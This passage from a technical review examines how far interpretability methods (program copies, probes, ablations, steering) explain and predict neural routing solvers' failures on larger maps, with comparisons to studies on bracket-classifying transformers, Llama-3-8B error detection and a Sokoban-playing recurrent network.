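The nearest-neighbour rule alone matches about 83% of choices in good TSP tours, which makes the copy's 94% agreement with POMO less impressive. Even if the copy got all of those choices right, it would match only about two thirds of the rest. It still does much better than single programs written by coding agents based on GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, which agreed with POMO 84.2% and 84.6% of the time, barely more than the nearest-neighbour rule.

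Duan and colleagues removed programs from the copies to test whether those programs explain the copies' choices. Removing the program with the highest weight changed the next city 94% of the time in POMO's TSP copy and 98% of the time in LEHD's. Removing a different program, picked at random, changed it less than 1% of the time. These tests concern only the copies, since the original solvers contain no such programs.

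Duan and colleagues also changed the maps and compared how the copies and the originals responded. To test the effect of isolation in LEHD, they moved the preferred city closer to its nearest unvisited neighbour while keeping its distance from the current city fixed. As a control, they moved it by the same angle in the opposite direction. The preference for the city was weaker in the less isolated position in 71% of cases for the copy and 76% for LEHD. POMO responded similarly to changes in a city's distance from the edge of the map.

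These experiments give causal evidence that isolation and position affect the original solvers' choices, at least in the selected cases. The researchers used only steps where the copy and the original agreed and the relevant programs accounted for most of the copy's preference. The match was weaker for another rule, which favours CVRP customers in areas of high demand. The copy responded as predicted in 97% of cases, but POMO in only 56%.

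Part of each copy remains unreadable because the router is a large neural network. Reducing the router from two layers to one, with the programs unchanged, widened the copy's greedy gap to POMO from 10.0% to 16.3%. A much simpler set of eight programs, totaling 51 lines of code, still came within 0.6% of POMO's tour length with search. The router's choice of program may therefore account for much of the copy's skill.

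The programs also don't reproduce the clockwise preference that Askari and colleagues described. None of the published summaries of POMO's 14 TSP programs includes one. In the copy of a CVRP network trained on 50 customers, one program favours the next customer anticlockwise around the depot, although Askari and colleagues found that POMO moves clockwise on the CVRP. The two studies used different POMO networks for the CVRP, and separately trained networks could learn opposite directions. But the absence of a clockwise rule on the TSP suggests that a copy can match most of a network's choices without capturing the overall pattern.

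On 500 cities, the greedy tours from POMO's copy are 14.6% shorter than POMO's, which would reduce a gap of 34% to about 14%. Because the copy performs so much better than POMO at this size, it is a poor explanation of POMO's failure. Duan and colleagues suggest that the programs depend less on the training size than POMO's activations do. LEHD's copy, by contrast, produces tours 4.9% longer than LEHD's.

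The readable code was more useful on maps whose cities lie in a narrow diagonal band. A good tour goes out along one side of the band and returns along the other. All 14 programs in the copy of POMO favoured nearby cities, and none left cities for the return trip. After Duan and colleagues added rules for keeping to one side, the copy's greedy gap fell from 24.2% to 7.0%. Adding a similar rule to POMO's own scores reduced its gap only from 38.2% to 36.9%, so the flaw found in the copy may not explain POMO's failure.

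### What counts as finding a heuristic

A description is useful if it predicts a solver's choices on maps that weren't used to produce it. For a study of failures, those maps should include some that the solver fails on. The program copies pass this test reasonably well at the training size but not at 500 cities, at least for POMO. The sweep is too loosely defined to test this way, because "clockwise, with trips inward and outward" does not specify which city comes next.

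Decoding information from a solver can suggest what to test, but the stop-removal results show why decoding alone cannot establish which heuristic the solver uses. An intervention can show that a choice depends on particular information, as steering does for LEHD's look-ahead, but it may not reveal the full rule. Knowing that later cities affect LEHD's scores is not enough to calculate those scores or predict when they will lead to a bad choice.

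The strongest causal evidence therefore concerns LEHD, the solver that degrades least, while the explanation for POMO's much larger failures rests mainly on a description. A direct test would be to find the activations that control POMO's inward and outward trips and suppress them without retraining the network. If its tours of 1,000 cities became much shorter, the pattern would be a cause of the failure, but if the tours stayed just as long, it would probably be a side effect.

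## Do internal measurements show which solvers will generalize?

Zhang, Cao and colleagues argue that internal measurements do show which solvers will generalize. They compared AM, POMO and LEHD, of which LEHD generalizes best to large instances. As the number of cities grew, the same few dimensions of LEHD's activations remained the most informative, while the leading dimensions of AM and POMO mostly changed. But the researchers already knew how well each solver generalized, three solvers are a very small sample, and some of the study's own figures don't fit the conclusion.

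### What the probes predict

Each probe takes the vectors of two cities or customers and predicts one fact about the pair.

| Probe | Problem | Fact to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | TSP | How far the candidate is from the current city |
| Short-sighted choice | TSP | Whether the candidate comes next on the shortest tour or is only the greedy choice |
| Capacity | CVRP | The sum of two customers' demands |
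| Shared route | CVRP | Whether two customers are on the same route in a solution from HGS |

To label examples of the short-sighted choice, the researchers compared each map's shortest tour with a nearest-neighbour tour and looked for a point where the two differed. On one map, the shortest tour goes from city 4 to city 3, while the nearest-neighbour tour goes from city 4 to city 5, which is closer. This makes the pair (4, 3) a correct example and (4, 5) an incorrect one. Because a map can have several shortest tours, they solved it again with the leg from 4 to 5 forced, and once more with the leg from 4 to 3 forbidden. Both tours were longer than the original shortest tour, which confirmed the labels.

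This probe's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random correct pair above a random incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe given only the distance scores 0.64. With 100 cities, the AUC is 0.76 for AM, 0.80 for POMO and 0.85 for LEHD. These probes also receive the products of matching entries in the two vectors, because AM and POMO score cities by multiplying vectors.

The AUC rises from the first attention layer to the last in all three networks. Over the same layers, the probe's accuracy on distance falls slightly, from about 99% of the variation explained after one layer to 97% for AM, 90% for POMO and 96% for LEHD after the last.

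Probe accuracy is a poor guide to generalization, however. When Zhang, Cao and colleagues ran the networks trained on 100 cities on maps of 200, the AUCs were 0.76, 0.80 and 0.86, almost the same as before, but POMO's optimality gap is about five times larger at 200 cities than at 100. The AUCs also rank POMO above AM, although AM builds shorter tours at 1,000 cities. On the CVRP, AM has the best score for shared routes (0.93, against 0.86 for LEHD and 0.80 for POMO) but the largest gap of the three at 100 customers.

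The researchers also probed the 2020 job shop dispatcher. Their probe separated pairs of operations in the required order from pairs in the wrong order with an AUC of 1. In a control where both groups had the correct order, the AUC fell to 0.5. Separating the pairs is probably easy because the dispatcher's inputs include each operation's earliest finishing time, which is always later for the later operation of a job. The experiment did not vary size, so it shows that probes work on scheduling networks but not that they can identify which networks will generalize.

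### Ranking the dimensions

The main evidence comes from a method that Zhang, Cao and colleagues call coefficient significance probing. It looks at the probe's coefficients instead of its accuracy. For the distance task, the probe is a linear regression:

predicted distance = b + Σ βₖ·cₖ + Σ γₖ·dₖ, with k running from 1 to 128

where c is the current city's vector and d is the candidate's. For yes-or-no tasks, a similar sum gives the log-odds of a yes. The method ranks the 256 coefficients by absolute size and tests whether each one differs significantly from zero. At the usual 5% level, about 13 of 256 useless dimensions would pass by chance, so the researchers also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings.

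Zhang, Cao and colleagues applied this to networks trained on 20 cities. In LEHD, dimensions 31 and 69 of the candidate's vector rank highest on the distance task, and dimensions 31 and 97 rank highest on the short-sighted choice, on maps of both 20 and 100 cities. The top pairs in AM and POMO change between 20 and 100 cities, but some of their top dimensions stay the same at 21 cities, where both solvers should still work well. The researchers conclude that a solver generalizes when it keeps using the same small set of dimensions, and gets worse when its knowledge becomes disorganized across dimensions.

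The table compares the published rankings more fully by showing how many of the top five dimensions at 20 cities are still in the top five at the larger size. It counts the current city's dimensions and the candidate city's separately.

| Solver | Test size | Distance | Short-sighted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 21 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| POMO | 21 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| AM | 100 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
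| POMO | 100 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LEHD | 100 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Two random sets of five would share only 0.1 dimensions on average, so chance doesn't explain the overlaps. But on the distance task, POMO keeps as many dimensions as LEHD, though in a different order. The clear contrast is on the short-sighted choice, where the one dimension AM keeps changes sign.

Some of the difference may come from the ranking method. AM's five largest distance coefficients at 20 cities lie between 0.071 and 0.092, so a little noise can reorder them, whereas LEHD's largest is more than twice its second largest. The probes also fit AM and POMO poorly, which makes their coefficients unreliable evidence of what those networks use. This method leaves out the products of matching entries, and without them a probe explains 25% of the variation in distance for AM, 20% for POMO and 94% for LEHD.

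LEHD's architecture offers another explanation. Its last step gives each candidate city j the score

uⱼ = w·rⱼ + b

where rⱼ is the city's final vector and the weights w are the same for every map. Whatever separates a good next city from a bad one has to appear along the direction w, at any size. AM and POMO compare each city's vector with a query that changes at every step, so no fixed set of dimensions has to carry the choice. LEHD's leading dimensions could therefore be the most stable of the three even if it generalized badly.

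### LEHD with two dimensions left

Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested whether LEHD uses its leading dimensions by setting parts of its final vectors to zero and running the solver again. The table gives LEHD's gap on 100 cities.

| Dimensions kept | Gap (%) |
|---|---|
| All 128 | 0.57 |
| Only 31 and 97 | 0.65 |
| Only 32 and 97 | 0.75 |
| Only 21 and 123 | 183.8 |
| Only 7 and 78 | 384.2 |
| All except 31 | 0.90 |
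| All except 97 | 1.80 |
| All except 31 and 97 | 60.4 |
| All except 98 and 126 | 0.62 |

LEHD still works on larger maps with only dimensions 31 and 97. Its gap at 1,000 cities is 3.56%, compared with 3.17% for the full vector. Removing dimensions 98 and 126 has little effect, even though 98 has unusually large activations and 126 has the largest probe coefficient outside the leading pair.

This experiment is an intervention, although Askari and colleagues describe all earlier interpretability work on routing solvers as correlational. It shows that LEHD's choices depend heavily on the two dimensions together. Neither is indispensable alone, and dimension 32 can largely substitute for dimension 31.

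All six of LEHD's decoder layers still run at full width in this experiment, and the cut to two dimensions comes just before the final score. By then, the full-width layers may have done most of the computation, including LEHD's look-ahead, leaving little more than a rating of each city in the two dimensions. The experiment therefore does not reduce LEHD to a two-number rule. Nobody made the same cuts in AM or POMO, so it is unclear whether those solvers fail because they lose dimensions they depend on.

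Dimensions 31 and 97 are the leading pair for the short-sighted choice in both the rankings and the cuts, which is also puzzling because the rankings are for a LEHD trained on 20 cities and the cuts are for one trained on 100. The numbering is arbitrary, so two networks with unrelated starting weights would share a given pair about once in 8,000 cases. Identical starting weights could explain the match. If both experiments used the network trained on 100 cities, then testing on 100 cities was not a size shift for LEHD, and the contrast with AM and POMO would mean much less.

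### Training LEHD to use fewer dimensions

If relying on a few dimensions helps a solver generalize, training it to do so should improve its results on unfamiliar maps. Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested this by retraining LEHD on 100 cities with a sparsity penalty, an extra term in the training objective that pushes the entries of the final vectors towards zero. They also tested the networks on the public TSPLIB instances. The table gives the gaps in per cent.

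| Penalty strength | 100 cities | 200 cities | 1,000 cities | TSPLIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.86 | 3.17 | 5.26 |
| 0.000001 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 2.87 | 4.94 |
| 0.00001 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 2.93 | 4.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 2.97 | 5.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 3.05 | 8.61 |

Every penalty lowers the gap at 1,000 cities, but by at most 0.3 percentage points. The weakest penalty helps most, and the benefit shrinks steadily as the penalty grows. If sparsity itself were responsible, we would expect the opposite. The strongest penalty also makes the TSPLIB results much worse but doesn't change the gap at 100 cities, the training size, so testing only at that size would not have revealed the damage.

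The differences at 1,000 cities are small enough that repeated training runs might reverse them. Askari and colleagues nearly halved LEHD's gap at that size by retraining it on clustered maps. Zhang, Cao and colleagues call their results preliminary. A more informative experiment would apply the penalty to POMO or AM, which have much more room to improve.

### Three solvers and one clear success

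LEHD is the only one of the three solvers that generalizes well. A measurement unrelated to generalization would still rank it first one time in three. The researchers could also choose among several tasks and ways of comparing dimensions, which makes it easier to find a pattern that fits.

LEHD differs from the others in both architecture and training signal. Zhang, Cao and colleagues also probed a POMO network trained, like LEHD, by supervised learning. On 100 cities, its AUC for the short-sighted choice was 0.81, versus 0.80 for the usual POMO, so the training signal seems to matter little for that score. They did not report whether supervised training made POMO's leading dimensions more stable.

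Their CVRP results fit the theory badly. When problems grow from 20 to 100 customers, AM keeps four of its top five dimensions on the capacity task and LEHD keeps two. On the shared-route task, AM keeps one and LEHD keeps none. By this measure, AM should generalize at least as well as LEHD, but in the tests by Askari and colleagues, LEHD held up far better than AM on 1,000 customers. The measure therefore fails the closest thing to an independent test, although the comparison is indirect because those networks trained on 100 customers instead of 20.

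### Probes improve as solvers improve

Studying many snapshots of a solver avoids the problem of having only three networks. Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2026), in *Probing Neural TSP Representations for Prescriptive Decision Support*, trained AM-style networks of three sizes on maps of 100 cities and saved a copy every 2,000 training steps. They then trained probes to answer two questions a planner might ask: which stop would save the most distance if dropped, and which leg of the best tour would add the most distance if it could not be used. Finding the true answers takes 101 runs of Concorde per map.

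The probes range from linear models to small attention networks. An attention probe using the largest solver's activations identified the best stop to drop 61.5% of the time, compared with 57.7% for the same kind of probe using only the coordinates and 50.3% using an untrained solver's activations. For the most critical leg, the probe was right 46.2% of the time using the trained solver's activations and 22% using the untrained solver's, but a simple formula for the shortest detour through one other city did better, at 54%.

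Probes generally became more accurate as the solvers improved. Across all saved copies, the rank correlation between solver quality and linear probe accuracy was 0.90 for dropping a stop and 0.69 for losing a leg. The correlations for attention probes were 0.46 and 0.64. In the smallest solver, however, the correlation for the critical leg's linear probe was −0.45, because the probe's accuracy rose early in training and then fell slightly. Copies from one training run are also far from independent, since solver quality and probe accuracy both tend to improve during training.

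Narad and colleagues measured solver quality on the same kind of map that the solvers trained on. Their result supports using probes to follow training, but does not show that a high probe score predicts good tours on larger maps. A measurement that tracks quality on training-like maps would rank POMO above AM, even though AM does better at 1,000 cities.

### How a mask affects what a network learns

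Training can also determine whether a solver's internals contain useful information about a constraint. On the CVRP, Zhang, Cao and colleagues found that a probe could recover the sum of two customers' demands when it received both customers' vectors from POMO's last encoder layer. The probe explained only 13% of the variation in that sum when it received just the products of the vectors' matching entries, which imitate how POMO scores customers. They suggest that such a network may rely on the mask to enforce the capacity limit.

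*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) compared policies trained with and without such a mask. The problems had 50 customers and could combine capacity limits with time windows, distance limits and other constraints. Afifi paired each of three encoders with two decoders. The hard-mask decoder can choose only customers that the vehicle can legally serve next. The recourse decoder can choose any unvisited customer, but training penalizes it for breaking a constraint. It also receives extra information about the remaining capacity and time.

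Afifi then searched for small changes to an instance, such as a longer time window or a smaller demand, that would make a forbidden alternative legal. The search succeeded at 3% to 6% of steps for the recourse policies and never for the hard-mask ones. The hard-mask rate stayed at zero even when Afifi let the search consider every unvisited customer, including the forbidden ones the mask normally hides, because these policies' next-best choice was almost always legal already.

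Afifi concludes that the difference lies in the trained policy and not just the mask. The recourse decoder's extra inputs may also contribute, since the inputs and the training changed together. The recourse policies are easier to analyze in this way but have larger average gaps, 2.8% to 2.9% compared with 1.4% to 1.8% for the hard-mask policies.

One of Afifi's encoders casts doubt on the idea that good solvers concentrate information in a few dimensions. It uses a mixture of experts, a layer that sends each input through only some of its sub-networks. Measured along single directions, this encoder seemed to represent several constraints worse than a plain graph encoder did, but most of the difference disappeared when Afifi measured several directions together. With a hard mask, it had the lowest average gap of all six policies. These results show that a representation can be spread across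 many dimensions and still be organized, but the gaps were measured at the training size, so they don't establish how the encoder would do on larger problems.

### What a larger sample should vary

A better test would change one property of the solver at a time. Researchers could train one copy of POMO with reinforcement learning and another with supervised learning, and separately vary the depth of the decoder while keeping the training signal fixed. They could also compare the ordinary and cluster-trained versions of LEHD, which differ only in their training maps. Each version would need several training runs from different starting weights to show how much the leading dimensions vary by chance.

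Researchers should choose the task, the number of dimensions and the rule for comparing them before measuring the gaps on larger instances. Otherwise, even with a larger sample, they could still fit the measurement to the results. With these choices fixed in advance and enough networks, the study would test whether the measurement can predict the gaps.

Even a successful measurement might save little work. The probe for short-sighted choices needs optimal tours at the new size, and solving 10,000 maps of 100 cities took Zhang, Cao and colleagues two to three days. Anyone who has those tours can run the solver and calculate its gap from optimal directly. The distance probe is much more practical because it needs only coordinates, but on that task POMO kept as many of its leading dimensions as LEHD did.

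## Has anyone predicted behaviour on unseen inputs from a network's internals?

Researchers have made such predictions in a few cases outside routing and scheduling, but none fully predicts when a network will fail. One team predicted which of two rules small networks would apply to unfamiliar strings of brackets. Another predicted which of a language model's answers were wrong. A third read a puzzle-playing network's plan from its activations and used its internals to solve puzzles larger than any in training. None of the routing studies described so far predicted a solver's gap on a new kind of map before measuring it.

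### Explaining a failure and predicting one

Researchers who know that POMO does badly on large maps can look inside the network for a cause and find several candidates, such as its small decoder, its normalization layers and its tendency to sweep around the map. All of these fit the result because the people who proposed them already knew it.

To make an advance prediction, researchers examine the network on familiar inputs, then state what it will do on unfamiliar ones before running it on them. If their account of the network is wrong, the prediction can fail.

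Ablation and activation patching also test an account of how a network works, but they do so by altering the network's activations. A new input changes only the data the network processes, so an account could pass one kind of test and fail the other.

Someone can also predict a network's behaviour correctly without being able to explain it. A person who knew only that LEHD re-encodes the remaining cities at every step might have guessed that it would handle large maps better than POMO, without knowing any rule that either network follows.

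### Two rules that fit the same brackets

The clearest case of prediction is in Li, Kaufmann and colleagues' *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). They trained networks to label strings of brackets as true or false, and chose strings to which two rules gave the same labels. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones when the string is read from left to right.

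| String | Equal numbers | Properly nested | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | Yes | Yes | Training, labelled true |
|)) | No | No | Training, labelled false |
|)( | Yes | No | Only in the test on unfamiliar strings |

Every training string satisfies both rules or neither, so we can't tell which rule a network has learned from its accuracy on similar strings. We can tell from the third kind of string, which a network will label true if it counts and false if it checks nesting.

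Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, networks built from attention layers, with one to three layers each. The networks varied in the number of attention heads, which are separate attention calculations run in parallel within a layer. They also varied in starting weights, training data order and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. All labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly.

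Given 1,000 unfamiliar strings, 66 of the networks labelled every string true, as the counting rule requires, and 28 labelled at least 90% of the strings false, as the nesting rule requires. Most of the others fell in between.

Eighteen networks followed a third rule on the unfamiliar strings, calling a string true if its first bracket was an opening one. They cannot have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, a network can contain a heuristic that has no visible effect until the inputs change.

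### Heads that track nesting

To predict each network's rule, the researchers compared how its attention heads distributed their weights at the end of a familiar string with the running count of opening minus closing brackets. In the string `()))`, the count is 1, 0, −1 and −2. The last two positions violate the nesting rule because the count there is below zero.

A head tracks violations on a string if there is a threshold t that separates the two kinds of position, so that either

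attention to position j ≥ t exactly when the count at j is below zero, or

attention to position j ≥ t exactly when the count at j is zero or more.

Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. Almost all such heads fall into two types. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to violations. A sign-matching head gives more weight to violations if the whole string ends with a count below zero, and more weight to the other positions otherwise.

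No one-layer network had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head classified most of the unfamiliar strings as false. Checking for a head would still miss some networks, because only 68% of those that classified most of these strings as false had one. The 96% also overstates how well a head predicts behaviour, because most two-layer networks tend towards the nesting rule anyway.

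A fairer test is to try each predictor on networks that were not used to fit it. The table gives each predictor's AUC for distinguishing networks that follow the nesting rule from those that do not, where guessing again scores 0.5. The hyperparameters are the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay, which the researchers chose before training.

| Predictor | Random held-out networks | Networks with a held-out combination of depth and weight decay |
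|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hyperparameters alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-out networks are chosen at random, their hyperparameters predict the rule better than their heads do. Someone who has seen how other networks with the same settings behave can predict the rule very well without examining the network's internals.

The hyperparameters predict no better than chance in the other test, but its design almost guarantees this. All 30 networks in a held-out group have the same depth and weight decay, so the only hyperparameter that varies is the number of heads, which has no significant effect on the rule. The test does show that the internals contain information about differences that the hyperparameters don't determine, such as those caused by different starting weights. Only six groups contained networks of both kinds,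 so the averages of 0.73 and 0.75 are based on six tests.

The results from the attention statistics are harder to reconcile with the idea that understanding the heads made the prediction possible. These statistics are general measurements, such as the largest attention weight and how much weight falls on the last tenth of the string, and none of them refers to nesting. A standard statistical model that used them still predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. The heads have the advantage that a person can see why they might be relevant.

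Li and colleagues also knew which two rules to expect, and therefore what kind of attention pattern to look for, because they had built the task around those rules.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

If a head that tracks nesting is a sign of the nesting rule, the network should use that head to apply the rule. The researchers tested this by forcing every head in a network to spread its attention evenly over the preceding brackets. For this test, they classified heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings.

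The change made answers on unfamiliar strings less consistent with the nesting rule in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but more consistent in networks with sign-matching heads. Sign-matching heads seem to interfere with the nesting rule, even though they are about as strongly associated with it as violation-detecting heads. Changing one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects, and so did replacing each head's attention with its average.

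Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Weight decay makes these heads more common, so they are probably not left over from early training.

The result is less clear when heads are classified by their behaviour on familiar strings, the only behaviour anyone could observe before the inputs change. Flattening attention then tends to weaken the nesting rule for both types of head, perhaps partly because a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings switch to detecting violations on unfamiliar ones. The claim that a predictive head can suppress its rule therefore applies mainly to heads classified by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings.

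Ablation tests on familiar inputs may miss components that matter a great deal on unfamiliar ones. In the same experiment, flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6%, but it often had large effects on unfamiliar strings. Across the networks, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24. Networks may contain several mechanisms that can replace one another on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones.

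### A second test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the prediction with 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. In training, these are always the same word.

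The two rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

All 79 networks had the same hyperparameters, so these could not help predict which rule each network would follow. The researchers looked for attention heads that put more than a fifth of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Whether a network had such a head predicted whether it would move the main auxiliary in unfamiliar sentences, with an AUC of 0.76. Ablating these heads changed the networks' behaviour by less than one percentage point on average.

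In the familiar sentences, the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a network that follows the simpler rule could use the same "main auxiliary-detecting head". The head's pattern on those sentences therefore doesn't justify its name or show which rule the network follows, though the head is still a useful predictor.

### Checking a language model's answers

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted errors instead of rules. They worked mainly with one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict which of its answers were correct when the wording or content of its questions changed.

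Their most successful method is counterfactual simulation. It starts from a simple account of how the model solves a task. In one task, the model reads that Anna and Ben were working at a school and that Ben decided to give a book to someone. It has to output the name that appears only once, which is Anna. Earlier research suggests that the model works out whether the answer is the first or the second name, stores that position and then retrieves the name. The check has five steps:

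1. Using familiar questions that the model answers correctly, find the part of its activations that stores the position. Moving this part from one question to another should change the answer in the way the account predicts.
2. Run the model on a new question, such as one about Chen and Dana in which Chen gives the book. Record its answer and the stored position. If it answers "Dana", the position should be "second".
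3. Run the model on the familiar question about Anna and Ben, but replace the stored position with the one from the new question.
4. See whether the answer changes from "Anna" to "Ben", the second name.
5. Repeat this with other familiar questions. The more often the answers match the expected position, the more likely the model's answer to the new question is to be correct.

The idea is that a correct answer usually comes from the same process that worked on familiar questions. If the stored position no longer has its usual effect, the answer probably came from a less reliable process.

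In another task, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds. This requires two stored facts: whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. The researchers checked each fact separately and found signs of a shortcut in which the model answers "no" without checking the second condition if the first fails.

Counterfactual simulation raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods across ten changed versions of five tasks, and it scored best on eight of the ten. The table gives AUCs for counterfactual simulation, for the best of several confidence scores, which use the probabilities the model gives to its own output, and for a linear probe on the last word of the question. The second column shows how much each change reduced the model's accuracy.

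| Task and change | Model's accuracy (%) | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, now in Chinese | 98 to 83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Prices, different currency sign | 96 to 91 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Countries of cities, examples from one country | 90 to 78 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, misleading extra option | 65 to 55 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
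| Refusing Harry Potter questions, longer passages | 97 to 96 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The method works best on the names task, where researchers know most about the model's internal process. For multiple-choice questions on subjects from algebra to law, they know only how the model selects an option, and the method's advantage over confidence is small.

The model must process each new question before the check can begin, so this is not strictly an advance prediction. Huang and colleagues also chose changes they knew would lower the model's accuracy. The method identifies which answers are likely to be wrong, but it would not by itself have predicted that Chinese names would cause errors.

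The check can also miss some errors because it takes the expected position from the model's own answer. If the model stored the wrong position and answered accordingly, the stored and expected positions would still match.

False alarms could be a problem when errors are rare. The test sets contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, but on the longer Harry Potter passages only about 4% of answers are wrong. At that rate, a check that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 20% of the correct answers would flag about 22 of every 100 answers, and only about three of those would be errors.

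### Do predictive features have to be causal?

In the bracket experiment, sign-matching heads predict the nesting rule while interfering with it. This is a counterexample to Huang and colleagues' conclusion that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour.

The two studies address different questions, which removes much of the conflict. Li and colleagues compare many networks to find out which rule each has learned. Anything that tends to develop alongside a rule can help identify that rule, even if it plays no part in applying it. They compare their approach to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to a person's response to painkillers without showing that one causes the other.

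Huang and colleagues compare many answers from one model. A feature that is part of the calculation is more likely to change when the calculation fails than one that merely accompanied the learning of a rule, which would probably be present whether the answer was right or wrong.

Huang and colleagues found that some features in the model's earlier layers strongly affect its answers but predict errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes these features easily in every case and makes its mistakes later.

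The weak correlation between ablation effects in the bracket networks also suggests a problem with counterfactual simulation, which checks for a mechanism that researchers identified on familiar questions. If a model answered an unfamiliar question correctly using a different mechanism, the method would wrongly flag the answer as an error. The results on Chinese names suggest that this rarely happened there, but it might be more common with questions that differ more from the familiar ones.

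### A plan inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is closer to routing than either of these cases, because a player builds a solution through a long series of choices and an early mistake can ruin the rest. The player pushes boxes around a grid until each stands on a target, but cannot pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with 1.29 million parameters that learned the game by reinforcement learning on 10 × 10 grids with four boxes. The network keeps a set of activations for every square and updates them nine times before each move.

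The researchers trained linear probes to predict, from the activations at each Sokoban square, which direction the network would next push a box from that square. The probes correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Probes on LEHD lose most of their accuracy within five steps, but they have to choose among dozens of unvisited cities rather than four directions.

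The network also uses this information. When the researchers edited the activations so that the probe indicated a different direction, the box moved in that direction 49% of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82.5% of cases. Some edits failed because the new direction would have trapped the box.

The plan decoded by the probe predicts the network's next moves on puzzles the probe has not seen. But these puzzles were the same size and kind as those in training, so the result doesn't show whether the predictions would hold for puzzles of a different size or kind.

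The probes also helped explain why the network sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a puzzle without touching a box, even though every step carries a penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it had learned to do this to gain time to improve its plan. At the start of these circles, the plan that the probes read was indeed worse than at similar points in other puzzles, with an accuracy score of 51% compared with 68%.

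If this explanation was right, the network should not need to circle once it has had time to compute without moving. Giving it six steps without moving at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The prediction about its behaviour was therefore successful, again on puzzles of the usual size.

### Larger puzzles than the network could accept

The original network cannot play on larger grids because its output layer accepts only a fixed number of activations. The part that forms the plan applies the same calculation at every square, so it has no such limit. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output layer with probes that read the next move at each square, combined the probes' answers into one choice, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

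They tested this version on puzzles from public collections. It solved 64 of the 484 puzzles (13%) that were larger than 10 × 10 in both dimensions, and 38 of the 203 (19%) that were larger in only one. The largest puzzles it solved had three to four times the area of the training grids.

Size only partly explains these low rates. Of the 486 puzzles from the same collections that fit within a 10 × 10 grid, the modified network solved 221, or 45%. People designed many of these puzzles to be hard, and the probes matched the original output layer on only 78% of moves in a separate set of medium-difficulty puzzles.

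The experiment revealed a usable skill that ordinary testing could not have found, because the original network could not accept the larger puzzles. The internals suggested that the planning part might still work, and it did in some cases, but they gave no indication of which puzzles it would solve.

The researchers found where the network stops working by testing it on larger and larger grids, rather than predicting it from the network's internals. They built simple zig-zag puzzles in which the network has to push boxes through a series of long corridors. It solved these on grids up to 15 × 15 but failed at 16 × 16 and above, however much time it had to compute.

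### How the plan grows and why it fades

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains the limit. They traced how the same network's weights construct a plan and found that the network stores each direction of movement in particular channels, which are layers of activations laid out like the grid. High activation at a square in a "right" channel means the plan is to push a box right from there.

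The network builds the plan in stages:

1. The positions of boxes and targets activate the channels at nearby squares.
2. Other weights extend these beginnings one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour continuing in a straight line over turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation. The weights that extend a path also carry this negative activation back along it, which erases the last few steps and lets another path develop.
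4. If two directions compete at the same square, each reduces the other's activation until the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues tested the third stage on a 20 × 20 puzzle in which the backward path runs into a wall. When they forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network did not erase the path and tried to plan straight through the wall. They also found path channels and the weights that extend them in four other networks trained from different starting points.

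On this account, the network fails on zig-zags because the activation fades as a path gets longer. The network trained only on small grids, so it never needed weights strong enough for long paths. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zags on grids up to 25 × 25. Larger factors could make the plan unstable or trap it in a loop.

The repair is good evidence that fading causes the failure, but the researchers already knew about the failure when they looked for its cause. They could have made an advance prediction by measuring how quickly activation fades on 10 × 10 grids. If it kept a fraction r of its strength at each square and the network needed at least a strength of θ to act on the plan, a path could be no longer than

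L = ln θ / ln r

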